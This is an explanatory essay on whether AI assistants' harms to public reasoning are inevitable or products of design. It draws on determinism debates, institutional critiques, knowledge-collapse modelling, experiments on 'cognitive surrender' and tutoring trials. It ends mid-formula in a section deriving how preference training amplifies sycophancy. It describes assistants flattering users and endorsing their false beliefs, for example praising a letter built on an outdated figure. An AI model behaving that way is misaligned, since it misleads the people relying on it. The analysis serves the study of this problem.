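# Are AI's Effects on Public Reasoning Inevitable or a Result of Design?

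## What would it mean for AI's harm to public reasoning to be inevitable?

Public reasoning is how members of a society form, test and exchange beliefs about shared questions, such as whether to build a bypass or whether a vaccine is safe. It happens in parliaments, in newspapers and at home. Since late 2022, a growing part of it has passed through chat assistants, which use large language models to answer questions, summarise the news and draft letters. Critics say these assistants damage public reasoning. Some defenders reply that the damage is small, and others that it comes from particular products and that better ones would avoid it. The cause matters because there is little point in asking a company to redesign its product if no design would help.

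The accusation covers three effects, which a local dispute can illustrate. Suppose a council proposes a bus lane on the high street. A shopkeeper drafts a letter against it and asks an AI assistant whether his argument holds up. The assistant praises the letter but doesn't mention that its central figure, a fall in trade, dates from two years before anyone proposed the lane. This is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what accuracy or good advice warrants.

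Forty other residents have an assistant write their submissions, and the council receives forty letters that make the same points in the same order. One man would have mentioned that delivery vans can't reach the pharmacy if he had written his own letter. This is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of outputs, expressions or opinions across a population. A councillor who used to read the traffic studies asks an assistant for a verdict, votes accordingly, and cannot give her reasons when a resident challenges her. This is weakened independent thinking. She has lost some of her habit of working questions out for herself, and perhaps some of her ability to do it.

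These effects can occur separately. Sycophancy alone would leave the shopkeeper and a cyclist across the road each more certain of opposite views, which is bad for testing beliefs but doesn't make them less varied. A perfectly candid assistant could still make everyone's letters alike. So there is no strong reason to expect a single cause, and even if one effect is found to be avoidable, the others may not be.

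### How developers make a chat assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and an effect could enter at any of them.

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. They run a huge amount of text through it and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually came next. A base model can continue a news report or a forum argument in the right style, but it is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it was trained on.

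Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model further on example requests and answers. People or other models write the answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Whoever supplies the examples therefore sets much of the tone, length and manner of the model's replies.

Then comes preference training, which makes a model favour answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. In the common version, raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people will prefer them. The usual assumption is that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

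P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the raters' actual choices. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. The formula has no term for truth, so the scores reflect whatever raters favor, which may include agreement with their own views as well as accuracy.

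The company builds a product around the finished model. It writes standing instructions that users normally don't see, decides whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and chooses the metrics it will use to judge success. The same model can be used in a tutoring program that holds back the solution and in a homework app that gives it immediately.

### Technological determinism and its critics

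Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties determine its social effects, whatever people choose. People argued about this view long before AI assistants existed. Its best-known slogan is Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist.

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967; reprinted in Smith, 1994, *Does Technology Drive History?*) splits Marx's remark into two claims. One is that productive technologies arrive in a roughly fixed sequence. Heilbroner, an economist, supported this claim by pointing to simultaneous inventions, the absence of great leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500) and the fair success of technical forecasting. He thought the sequence depends on what a society knows and can make. Building a steam engine takes someone who can cast a large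 iron cylinder accurately, and a working steam industry takes many such people. He conceded that all this made his claim only plausible.

Heilbroner's other claim is about technology's effects, and it bears more directly on AI. Craftsmen in the hand-mill era could work at home and at their own hours, but the steam-mill needed less skilled workers on one site, on a strict timetable, with managers to coordinate them. Heilbroner held that the machinery itself required these changes. But the Soviet Union ran similar machinery under a different political order, so he thought "industrial manager" would have been more accurate than Marx's "industrial capitalist". He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. He predicted that the computer would bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but would not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar.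 By the same reasoning, any chat assistant worth using may bring some change in how people look things up, but the flattery in its replies may be avoidable.

In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways a technology can have political effects. In the first, the effects come from how somebody designed it. His famous example is the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built parkway bridges too low for buses and so kept people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beach. The story may not be true, and the social scientist Allan Dafoe called it alleged when he retold it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. It still illustrates an avoidable effect, because a higher bridge could have carried the same road and let buses through. In the second, Winner argued, the technology requires or strongly favours a certain kind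 of politics however anyone arranges the details. Nuclear power, for example, needs central control and heavy security, while solar power can do without either.

Many claims about AI fall between Winner's two cases because they concern affordances, the uses that a tool's properties make easy and therefore likely. For example, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI's affordances wear down civic institutions. An affordance is weaker than a requirement, since a tool can make it easy for the councillor to skip the reading without requiring it.

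Sociologists made the sharpest attack on determinism. Pinch and Bijker's 1984 paper *The social construction of facts and artefacts* treated technologies as products of negotiation between social groups. A design has "interpretative flexibility" while different groups still see different problems in it, and it reaches "closure" when the argument stops and one version comes to look obvious. Their main technological case was the bicycle. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes from UMSL. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. They came round because the tyre was fast, although Dunlop had not been trying to increase speed.

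Economic institutions can be just as contingent. When the railways brought grain to Chicago, the city's merchants handled it with grain elevators and a futures market. The essay *Technological inevitability* (2008) argues that several other arrangements would have worked about as well.

The bicycle example supports both sides, however. Cyclists' interests decided which problem counted, but not how fast the tyre was, and people who race will sooner or later adopt whatever is faster. Constructivists, as followers of Pinch and Bijker became known, had less to say about such pressures. A later article, *The Social Construction of Technology*, tried to fix this by using organisational sociology and political economy to account for the structures within which the groups bargain.

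The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut and recalled that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England had stopped electrification for years. But he did not think such freedom lasts. *Does Technology Drive History?*, from The Frailest Thing, explains that his term "technological momentum" refers to the inertia of complex technological systems. One source of this inertia is money already spent. Once a country has built spread-out cities around the car, it is hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians. If Hughes is right, the design of chat assistants is easier to change now than it will be in twenty years. Dafoe, however, suspects that people overestimate the importance of early choices, and that the path a society took was often the cheaper and more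 workable one all along.

Dafoe developed a theory in his doctoral thesis and the resulting paper, "On Technological Determinism", to try to explain why close study keeps finding human choice while the long view keeps finding trends that nobody chose. His explanation is selection, in which people can do as they like with a new technology until some group uses it to gain an advantage, and then the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. An old saying against determinism is that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

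His main case is Japan. He says the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and the technology lapsed for some two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan deliberately set out to learn everything the West knew. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it lasted only until foreigners with better weapons chose to end it.

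The Japanese example is unusually clean, as Dafoe says himself, and the selection pressure in it came from war. He grants that military competition has declined a great deal, and his interviewer pointed out that the sea had given Japan a freedom that a country on the steppe would have lacked. For chat assistants, the pressure would have to be mainly commercial. Selection also spreads a trait only if the trait gives an advantage or comes attached to something that does. This condition is easy to miss in the Japanese example because cannon obviously gave an advantage. People have to measure whether flattery wins customers as reliably as cannon won battles.

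### Inevitability by technology and inevitability by incentives

This history yields two claims that people tend to confuse when they call an effect "inevitable". Inevitability by technology is the claim that any usable version of the technology would produce the effect. It descends from Heilbroner's example of the steam-mill and Winner's example of the nuclear plant. An assistant that refuses every question flatters nobody, but it isn't a counterexample because it isn't usable. However, anyone could rescue the claim by declaring each harmless assistant unusable after the fact, so whoever makes it should say beforehand how useful an assistant has to be to count as usable.

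Inevitability by incentives is the claim that better designs are possible but competition keeps them from surviving. It applies Dafoe's idea of selection to a commercial setting. Every developer might prefer to sell a candid assistant, but a developer that did so alone could lose users.

A third view, opposed to both, is that the effect depends on design choices that developers could make differently and still stay in business. This is roughly what Pinch and Bijker, or Hughes's account of younger technological systems, would lead us to expect.

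A single good assistant without the effect would refute the claim that the technology makes the harm inevitable. It would not refute the claim that incentives make the harm inevitable, because that claim allows for such assistants. To refute the second claim, the assistant would also have to keep its users, or its rivals would have to start copying it. The answer may also be mixed, with some homogenisation that no design can remove and any beyond that depending on developers' choices.

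### Three tests

Researchers could test whether the harm is inevitable by giving two groups of people the same model but instructing it, for one group only, to ask for the user's own view before answering. They could then compare how well each group reasons about a new question without AI. If the results differ, product choices matter. If the harm persists across many quite different designs, that would support the view that the technology makes it inevitable. But the cause might instead be how the developer trained that particular model, and researchers can only try the designs they have thought of.

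Researchers can also compare training stages by measuring a tendency in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and again after preference training. A tendency already present in the base model points to the training text or to prediction itself, which every developer shares. A jump at preference training points to what the raters rewarded. The comparison is awkward because a base model does not really hold conversations. Its result can also be ambiguous. A developer can instruct its raters differently, but if they rewarded flattery because people in general like it, the market will reward it too.

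Neither of these does much to test inevitability by incentives. That requires keeping the technology the same and varying the payoffs, for example by comparing similar models under subscriptions and under advertising, or by looking at what developers release before and after an influential ranking begins to penalise sycophancy. Such changes are structural design, meaning they alter the rules, measurements or payoffs under which developers build systems, rather than one system. If products improve when payoffs change, the incentives were causing the harm, and it was inevitable only while they stayed as they were. Clean evidence will be scarce, because companies choose their own business models and those that choose advertising probably differ in other ways.

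### Why a possible design may never appear

Experiments on products and on training can show that developers could have designed a system differently, but not that anyone will. Heilbroner gives the example of manufacture with interchangeable parts, a technique that was available in three countries but took hold in only one. It appeared first in France and then independently in England, and failed in both because governments were not interested and there was no market incentive. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour costs were high and there were no guild traditions against it. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could in principle have invented before the car, but which drivers waited decades for.

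The opposite mistake is to assume that developers cannot do what they will not do under present conditions. Heilbroner thought that determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, when technical change was no longer restrained and the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On that reading, harm that incentives now make inevitable could become avoidable if institutions changed. Believing that the harm is inevitable can also help make it so. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences, even if technology does not drive history. For example, a developer that is sure its rivals will release a more flattering assistant has a reason to release one first.

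## Does reliance on AI weaken public reasoning under any design?

Of the three effects, weakened independent thinking looks the hardest to prevent through design. Flattery is a fault in an assistant's answers, which a developer can at least try to correct. But the councillor who asks for a verdict on the bus lane may get a sound one and still be unable to explain her vote to a resident. People use assistants to save themselves work, and often they would have learned by doing that work. If that is generally true, more accurate assistants could make the problem worse.

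### The case that AI damages institutions even when it works

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the fullest recent argument of this kind. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Their definition of AI includes language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated systems such as content moderation.

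Hartzog and Silbey define institutions as sets of shared norms and values that govern a field, such as medicine or higher education. Hospitals and universities are organisations in which people put those norms into practice. Institutions last because people take on roles in them, pass on skills, answer for their decisions and slowly revise the rules, and because outsiders keep trusting them. A newspaper that fails to print corrections, for example, loses some of that trust. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI's affordances work against each of the things that make institutions last.

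Fluent answers look reliable, so staff hand skilled tasks to AI and lose the skills from lack of practice. The organisation also loses occasions for passing on know-how, such as when one employee takes over from another and adapts the old way of working. Hartzog and Silbey argue that if the system is wrong, somebody has to find and fix its mistakes, but if it is right, the people around it become less skilled and less valued. The institution then loses its surest way of keeping its knowledge up to date. Their claim about right answers matters most for inevitability, because it doesn't depend on any defect that engineers could remove.

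Decisions suffer because rules inside software are hard to see. When an insurer's filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that her costs have risen. Neither she nor the insurer's staff can easily examine the rule, argue about it or decide which cases it suits. A machine also has nothing to lose, so it can't show the courage that institutions sometimes depend on. The article's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be a system error.

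People also become isolated when they take questions to an assistant instead of to colleagues and neighbours, and an agreeable, personalised assistant gives them less practice with people who disagree. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it. In the study, 54% of recipients saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. This is evidence about bad AI output, but the argument is supposed to hold for good output too. According to Hendrix's summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), Hartzog and Silbey think the damage mostly occurs when AI is "working exactly as intended".

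The last step in Hartzog and Silbey's argument is that whole populations can't reasonably be expected to resist a shortcut indefinitely, even if a careful person could use AI only where it does no harm. In a draft of the article, they therefore conclude that AI will substantially harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

### All possible AI, or the AI we have?

Taken literally, that phrase means no design would help. Elsewhere the paper's argument is narrower. The abstract's criticism is of "current AI systems", and the draft refers to AI's "current core functionality" and to its use in existing economic and social systems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admired the paper, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he asked for the word "Generative" to be added to the paper's title, since the critique applies to present approaches and not to every possible approach.

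Hartzog and Silbey's answer to people who favour better design shows that more than wording is at stake. They discuss a framework by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI into a bureaucracy only where named humans remain accountable, staff can check that the system works, and it doesn't damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey accept that better institutional and technological design could in theory avoid the loss of accountability, but reply that such protections are weakened where people face strong incentives to make money or finish quickly. That may well be true, but it is an argument that incentives make the loss inevitable.

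One of their own footnotes contains evidence against even that. Commercial legal databases once offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students on their platforms. Several institutions responded by building free public collections of legal materials and helping others do the same. This was expensive and went against the commercial pressure, but the collections still exist.

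Hartzog and Silbey's remedies also fit the narrower reading. They dismiss ethics principles, consent forms and risk-management guardrails as half measures, and recommend outright bans on certain practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with electoral reform and local action. Anyone who thought every possible AI system ruined institutions would have to ask for a much wider ban.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objected on different grounds in January 2026. His question is what AI is supposed to be worse than. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he complains that the comparison seems to be with institutions as they ought to function, which is not how they operate in practice. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's best example. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative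 to imperfect AI help is usually no help at all, so it is misleading to compare the AI with a competent lawyer. (Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude had been "exceptionally helpful" in drafting his text.)

Perlman's objection counts heavily against the phrase "death sentence", which is a claim about the net result, but it does less to show that the harm is avoidable. A legal chatbot might help thousands of tenants and still deprive young lawyers of the simple cases they used to learn from. Its benefits could outweigh that loss even if no design could prevent it.

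Horwitz thinks the baseline question is somewhat beside the point, but he argues that respect for institutional roles was declining before chat assistants existed. His example is the New York Times in 2020, when reporters objected to a decision by the opinion editor, James Bennet, about a section that wasn't theirs, and the publisher gave way. On this view, AI is "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Anyone who finds that institutions weakened after AI arrived therefore needs a comparison group before blaming AI.

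### A model of how good advice could erode shared knowledge

If correct answers do make people less skilled, it matters how large the loss is and when it outweighs the benefit of the answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) try to work this out mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They study "agentic" AI, by which they mainly mean systems that tailor advice to one person's circumstances.

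Everyone in the model needs correct general knowledge, which is the same for all, and a correct understanding of their own situation. In the bus-lane dispute, general knowledge might include what usually happens to trade when a street loses its parking, while the shopkeeper's own situation includes where his customers come from. The model assumes that knowing your own situation has no value without the general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom can't treat the patient if she misunderstands the disease.

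When people make an effort to learn, they learn about their own situation, which benefits them directly, and about general matters, which adds to a common pool of knowledge that later people draw on. Each person's contribution to the pool is too small to benefit them, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work at learning. For example, an engineer who traces a rare bug gets her own system running again, but she would gain very little from writing up the fix, even though it would help many strangers.

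In simplified notation, a person's expected payoff is:

a·G(X) + b·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about her own situation. G gives the chance of being close enough to the truth at a given precision. The number a is the value of general knowledge by itself, and b is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the cost of effort e, which climbs more steeply when α is larger. Y has three parts:

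Y = s + k·e + τ

Here s is what she knew to begin with, k·e is what she learns through effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. G flattens out as precision rises, so if τ is already high, another hour of study adds little, and she studies less. Her choice is rational, and the advice makes her better off in the short run.

The harm comes later, through the pool:

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + c·N·e) + v

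N is the number of people who pool what they learn, c is how much each unit of effort contributes, and v is how fast the world changes. Knowledge goes out of date at a rate set by v, and only fresh effort replaces it, so when effort drops, the stock of shared general knowledge, X, falls. A lower X makes effort less worthwhile, because there is little point in working out your own situation if you don't understand the general one. If residents stop looking into how bus lanes affect streets like theirs, later residents inherit less knowledge and have less reason to study the effects on their own street.

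### When the model predicts collapse

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for a little more effort falls. The elasticity ε = 1/(α − 1) measures this as the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in that reward. The threshold is 4, at which a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third, which is a very strong response.

The threshold of 4 comes from how effort changes when general knowledge, X, is close to zero. The effort needed to stop X shrinking is then proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the chosen effort falls faster than the needed effort, and the remaining knowledge disappears. If ε is below 4, people always put in more than enough effort to rebuild, and any remaining knowledge, however little, grows back to a stable level.

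There is no trap when ε is below 4, but more accurate advice still lowers the stable level of general knowledge. That level approaches zero only as the advice nears perfect accuracy.

When ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a society's general knowledge settles at a high level if it starts with enough, but otherwise falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed. Once accuracy passes the threshold, general knowledge falls to zero in every society, however much it had at first, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse. The long-run level drops suddenly at the threshold, so a society could be close to it without seeing much decline.

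Under a fairly mild technical assumption, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls, because each improvement in advice is worth less than the last, while the general knowledge being lost becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. The best accuracy is below the collapse threshold. When the pool of contributors is very large, the ratio of the best accuracy to the threshold approaches 1/α, which Acemoglu and colleagues present as a reason to stay away from the threshold. But an elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the threshold, and a regulator who aimed for it would have a narrow margin.

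### What policy or design could change in the model

The most direct intervention is to limit AI's accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, describes a two-phase policy. A temporary moratorium on agentic AI would let general knowledge recover above the tipping point, and a permanent cap on accuracy would follow. The cap would mean deliberately making advice worse, and it is hard to imagine patients or investors accepting this. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, calls the remedy politically infeasible.

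Pooling is a more attractive option because better forums, repositories and professional networks always improve welfare in the model and make collapse less likely. But the returns diminish quickly, because the AI accuracy a society can tolerate without collapse rises only with the logarithm of the pool's size. For large pools, growing from one million contributors to ten million raises that limit about as much as growing from ten million to a hundred million.

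Institutions can also make people's effort to learn less sensitive to AI. Medical schools that require years of training keep their students learning regardless of what AI can tell them, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite medicine as a field that such rules protect.

The most important design choice is what kind of information the AI provides. In this model, more general knowledge makes people's own effort more worthwhile, and only advice about their particular case replaces it. An assistant could explain to the councillor how to read a traffic study, which would make her own reading more productive, or it could tell her how to vote. The collapse result therefore applies to using AI for advice about particular cases, which is the use companies are most eager to sell, and doesn't cover every assistant that people would find useful.

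*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects that the basic model doesn't let AI produce any general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with an extension in which AI generates new data. General knowledge then never quite reaches zero, but the rest of their argument holds as long as the AI's data can't fully replace what people find out. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* makes a more damaging criticism when it points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a real society is in the safe region or the dangerous one.

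The best-known evidence for the model is a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the prediction that people contribute less when they can get private answers. But some of the missing posts may have been repeats of questions already answered there, and losing those would not shrink the common pool of knowledge. The decline also doesn't measure how close the elasticity is to 4.

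### Do people check the advice?

The people in the model know exactly how accurate their AI is and reduce their effort accordingly. Real users may do worse. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan in advance.

Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Some participants worked alone, and others had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot accurate on some questions and wrong on others.

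In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half the questions. Compared with people who worked alone, they scored 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, as when a person uses a calculator for one step but stays in charge of the problem. According to Ars Technica figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants across the experiments accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

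These results are less gloomy than the name suggests if the only concern is getting answers right. If people rely on a chatbot to the same extent however reliable it is, a gain of 25 points when it is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong balance out at 37.5% accuracy, and any higher accuracy raises the average score. Most assistants would be more accurate than that on most ordinary questions. The harm comes from the errors people accept and their confidence in them. Public reasoning also requires more than correct answers. If the councillor has adopted a verdict without examining it, she can't defend it when it is right and will have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

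The later experiments tested whether circumstances could make people more careful. Time pressure lowered scores, but people still did better with an accurate chatbot and worse with a faulty one. In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. That is a large improvement, but participants still accepted most of the faulty advice.

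Public questions rarely offer such conditions. The councillor won't learn a minute after the vote whether the bus lane will hurt trade, and she may never find out. But she knows the street and has opinions about it, whereas the participants had no stake in the puzzles beyond the payment. Shaw told PsyPost that structured reasoning tasks don't fully show how people use AI in ordinary life.

People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) surrendered more often. These are correlations, but they show that people don't all respond to an assistant in the same way.

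The experiments varied the chatbot's accuracy and its users' situation, but not how it answered. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause the surrender. So a chatbot that first asked for the user's reasoning, or gave two competing answers, might have produced quite different results.

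A short experiment can't show whether people lose a skill they already have, and the best-known evidence on that comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors were experienced specialists. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

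### The same model as a crutch and as a tutor

Schools have provided the clearest test of whether design matters. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). A teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or AI.

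The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had their textbook and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. For each problem, teachers had supplied the solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

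| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with textbook group | Exam grades without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with GPT Base often asked it for the answer. They did better in practice but worse in the exam than classmates without AI, and they did not realise that they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor did no worse in the exam than the classmates without AI.

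Both groups used the same model, so the loss can't be a fixed property of the technology, at least for school mathematics. GPT Tutor was also usable, since it raised practice grades far more than the ordinary chatbot did. It therefore meets the condition for a counterexample to inevitability by technology. However, the students who used it did only about as well in the exam as those with a textbook, so the design prevented harm without producing a measurable benefit.

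The models in this trial are now old. GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right when students used it in the plain chat window. Current systems make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they mislead students less often, but they are also more tempting to copy from. It isn't clear which change matters more, and there is no reason to expect the 17% figure to hold today.

Later studies support the same conclusion. Greg Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), gave 194 Harvard physics students a carefully scripted AI tutor for one lesson and a well-taught class for another. This tutor also used a GPT-4 model. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, but the researchers tested them straight afterwards, so they could not tell how much of the learning would last.

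*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi, reports a trial of a newer system with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before a pupil saw it. Pupils who had worked with the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had worked with human tutors alone. The trial was small, and the companies that ran it sell or develop such products.

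Adults who use an assistant to get a job done look more like the GPT Base group. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who had the assistant write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

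It would be harder to build a tutor for public questions. GPT Tutor could give good hints because teachers had supplied the solution to every problem. Nobody can supply a correct answer about the bus lane, and an assistant that steers the councillor towards one with hints might influence her more than an open recommendation would. The Turkish students also had to use the tool they were given and knew that an exam was coming, whereas the councillor has no exam and can switch to an assistant that recommends how to vote if the first one makes her do the reading.

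## Where does sycophancy come from in training?

The shopkeeper's AI assistant praised his letter against the bus lane and didn't tell him that its main statistic was out of date. Developers don't ask for this behaviour, so it must arise somewhere in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The standard explanation is that it comes from preference training. People rate agreeable answers more highly, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

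The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises it, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common kind of preference training that uses a reward model.) Many later papers repeated the explanation, mostly without checking how sycophantic models were before preference training.

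If sycophancy comes from raters' taste for flattery, customers probably share that taste and the market will reward flattery too. If it comes from data that developers chose for other reasons, they could choose different data and perhaps lose nothing.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement among raters could have a large or a small effect on the finished model. Shapira and colleagues work out which, beginning with the model as it stands just before preference training, usually after fine-tuning. For each prompt, training balances reward against the penalty for drifting from this starting point by maximising

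average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how much weight training gives to reward. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, because the extra reward exactly matches the extra divergence. This happens when the logarithm of (new probability ÷ old probability) equals β times the answer's reward r, minus a constant that is the same for every answer. So

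new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, w = e^(βr), and then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of w over the starting model's answers.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of agreement after training is the average of A·w divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the original rate gives

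change in agreement = [avg(A·w) − avg(A)·avg(w)] / avg(w) = Cov(A, w) / avg(w)

The weights are always positive, so agreement with the false belief rises exactly when agreeing is positively correlated with the weight.

Suppose a starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5, and β is 2. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 for agreement and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for correction. Multiplying each weight by its starting share gives 0.3 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22 and 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 1.90, so the new rate of agreement is 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%. A half-point gap in reward means raters pick the agreeing answer only 62% of the time, yet this mild preference nearly doubles the rate of agreement. With β at 4, the rate would reach 76%.

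The effect also depends on the starting rate. With the original β of 2, a model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time would end up at 2.7%, so preference training can do little harm on questions where the starting model almost never endorses the user's belief.

Raters can also favour agreement without making the model more sycophantic, because the exponential gives extra influence to very high rewards. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. Corrections earn less on average, so very gentle training raises agreement slightly. But at β = 1, the rare corrections that earn 5 outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls from 30% to about 7%.

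Counting how often raters choose agreement can be misleading in a similar way. If the reward model fits their choices exactly, the average reward for agreeing answers minus that for corrections equals the average of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. For example, if four in five agreeing answers win 75% of the time and the rest are so bad that they win 0.5% of the time, agreement wins about 60% of comparisons. But agreeing answers get slightly lower rewards on average, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

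Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater may also share the user's mistaken belief and take a correction for an error. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but did not test this.

### A penalty on agreement

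The same mathematics yields a remedy. Shapira and colleagues require that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, they find the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary preference training would have produced. Developers could reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

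λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

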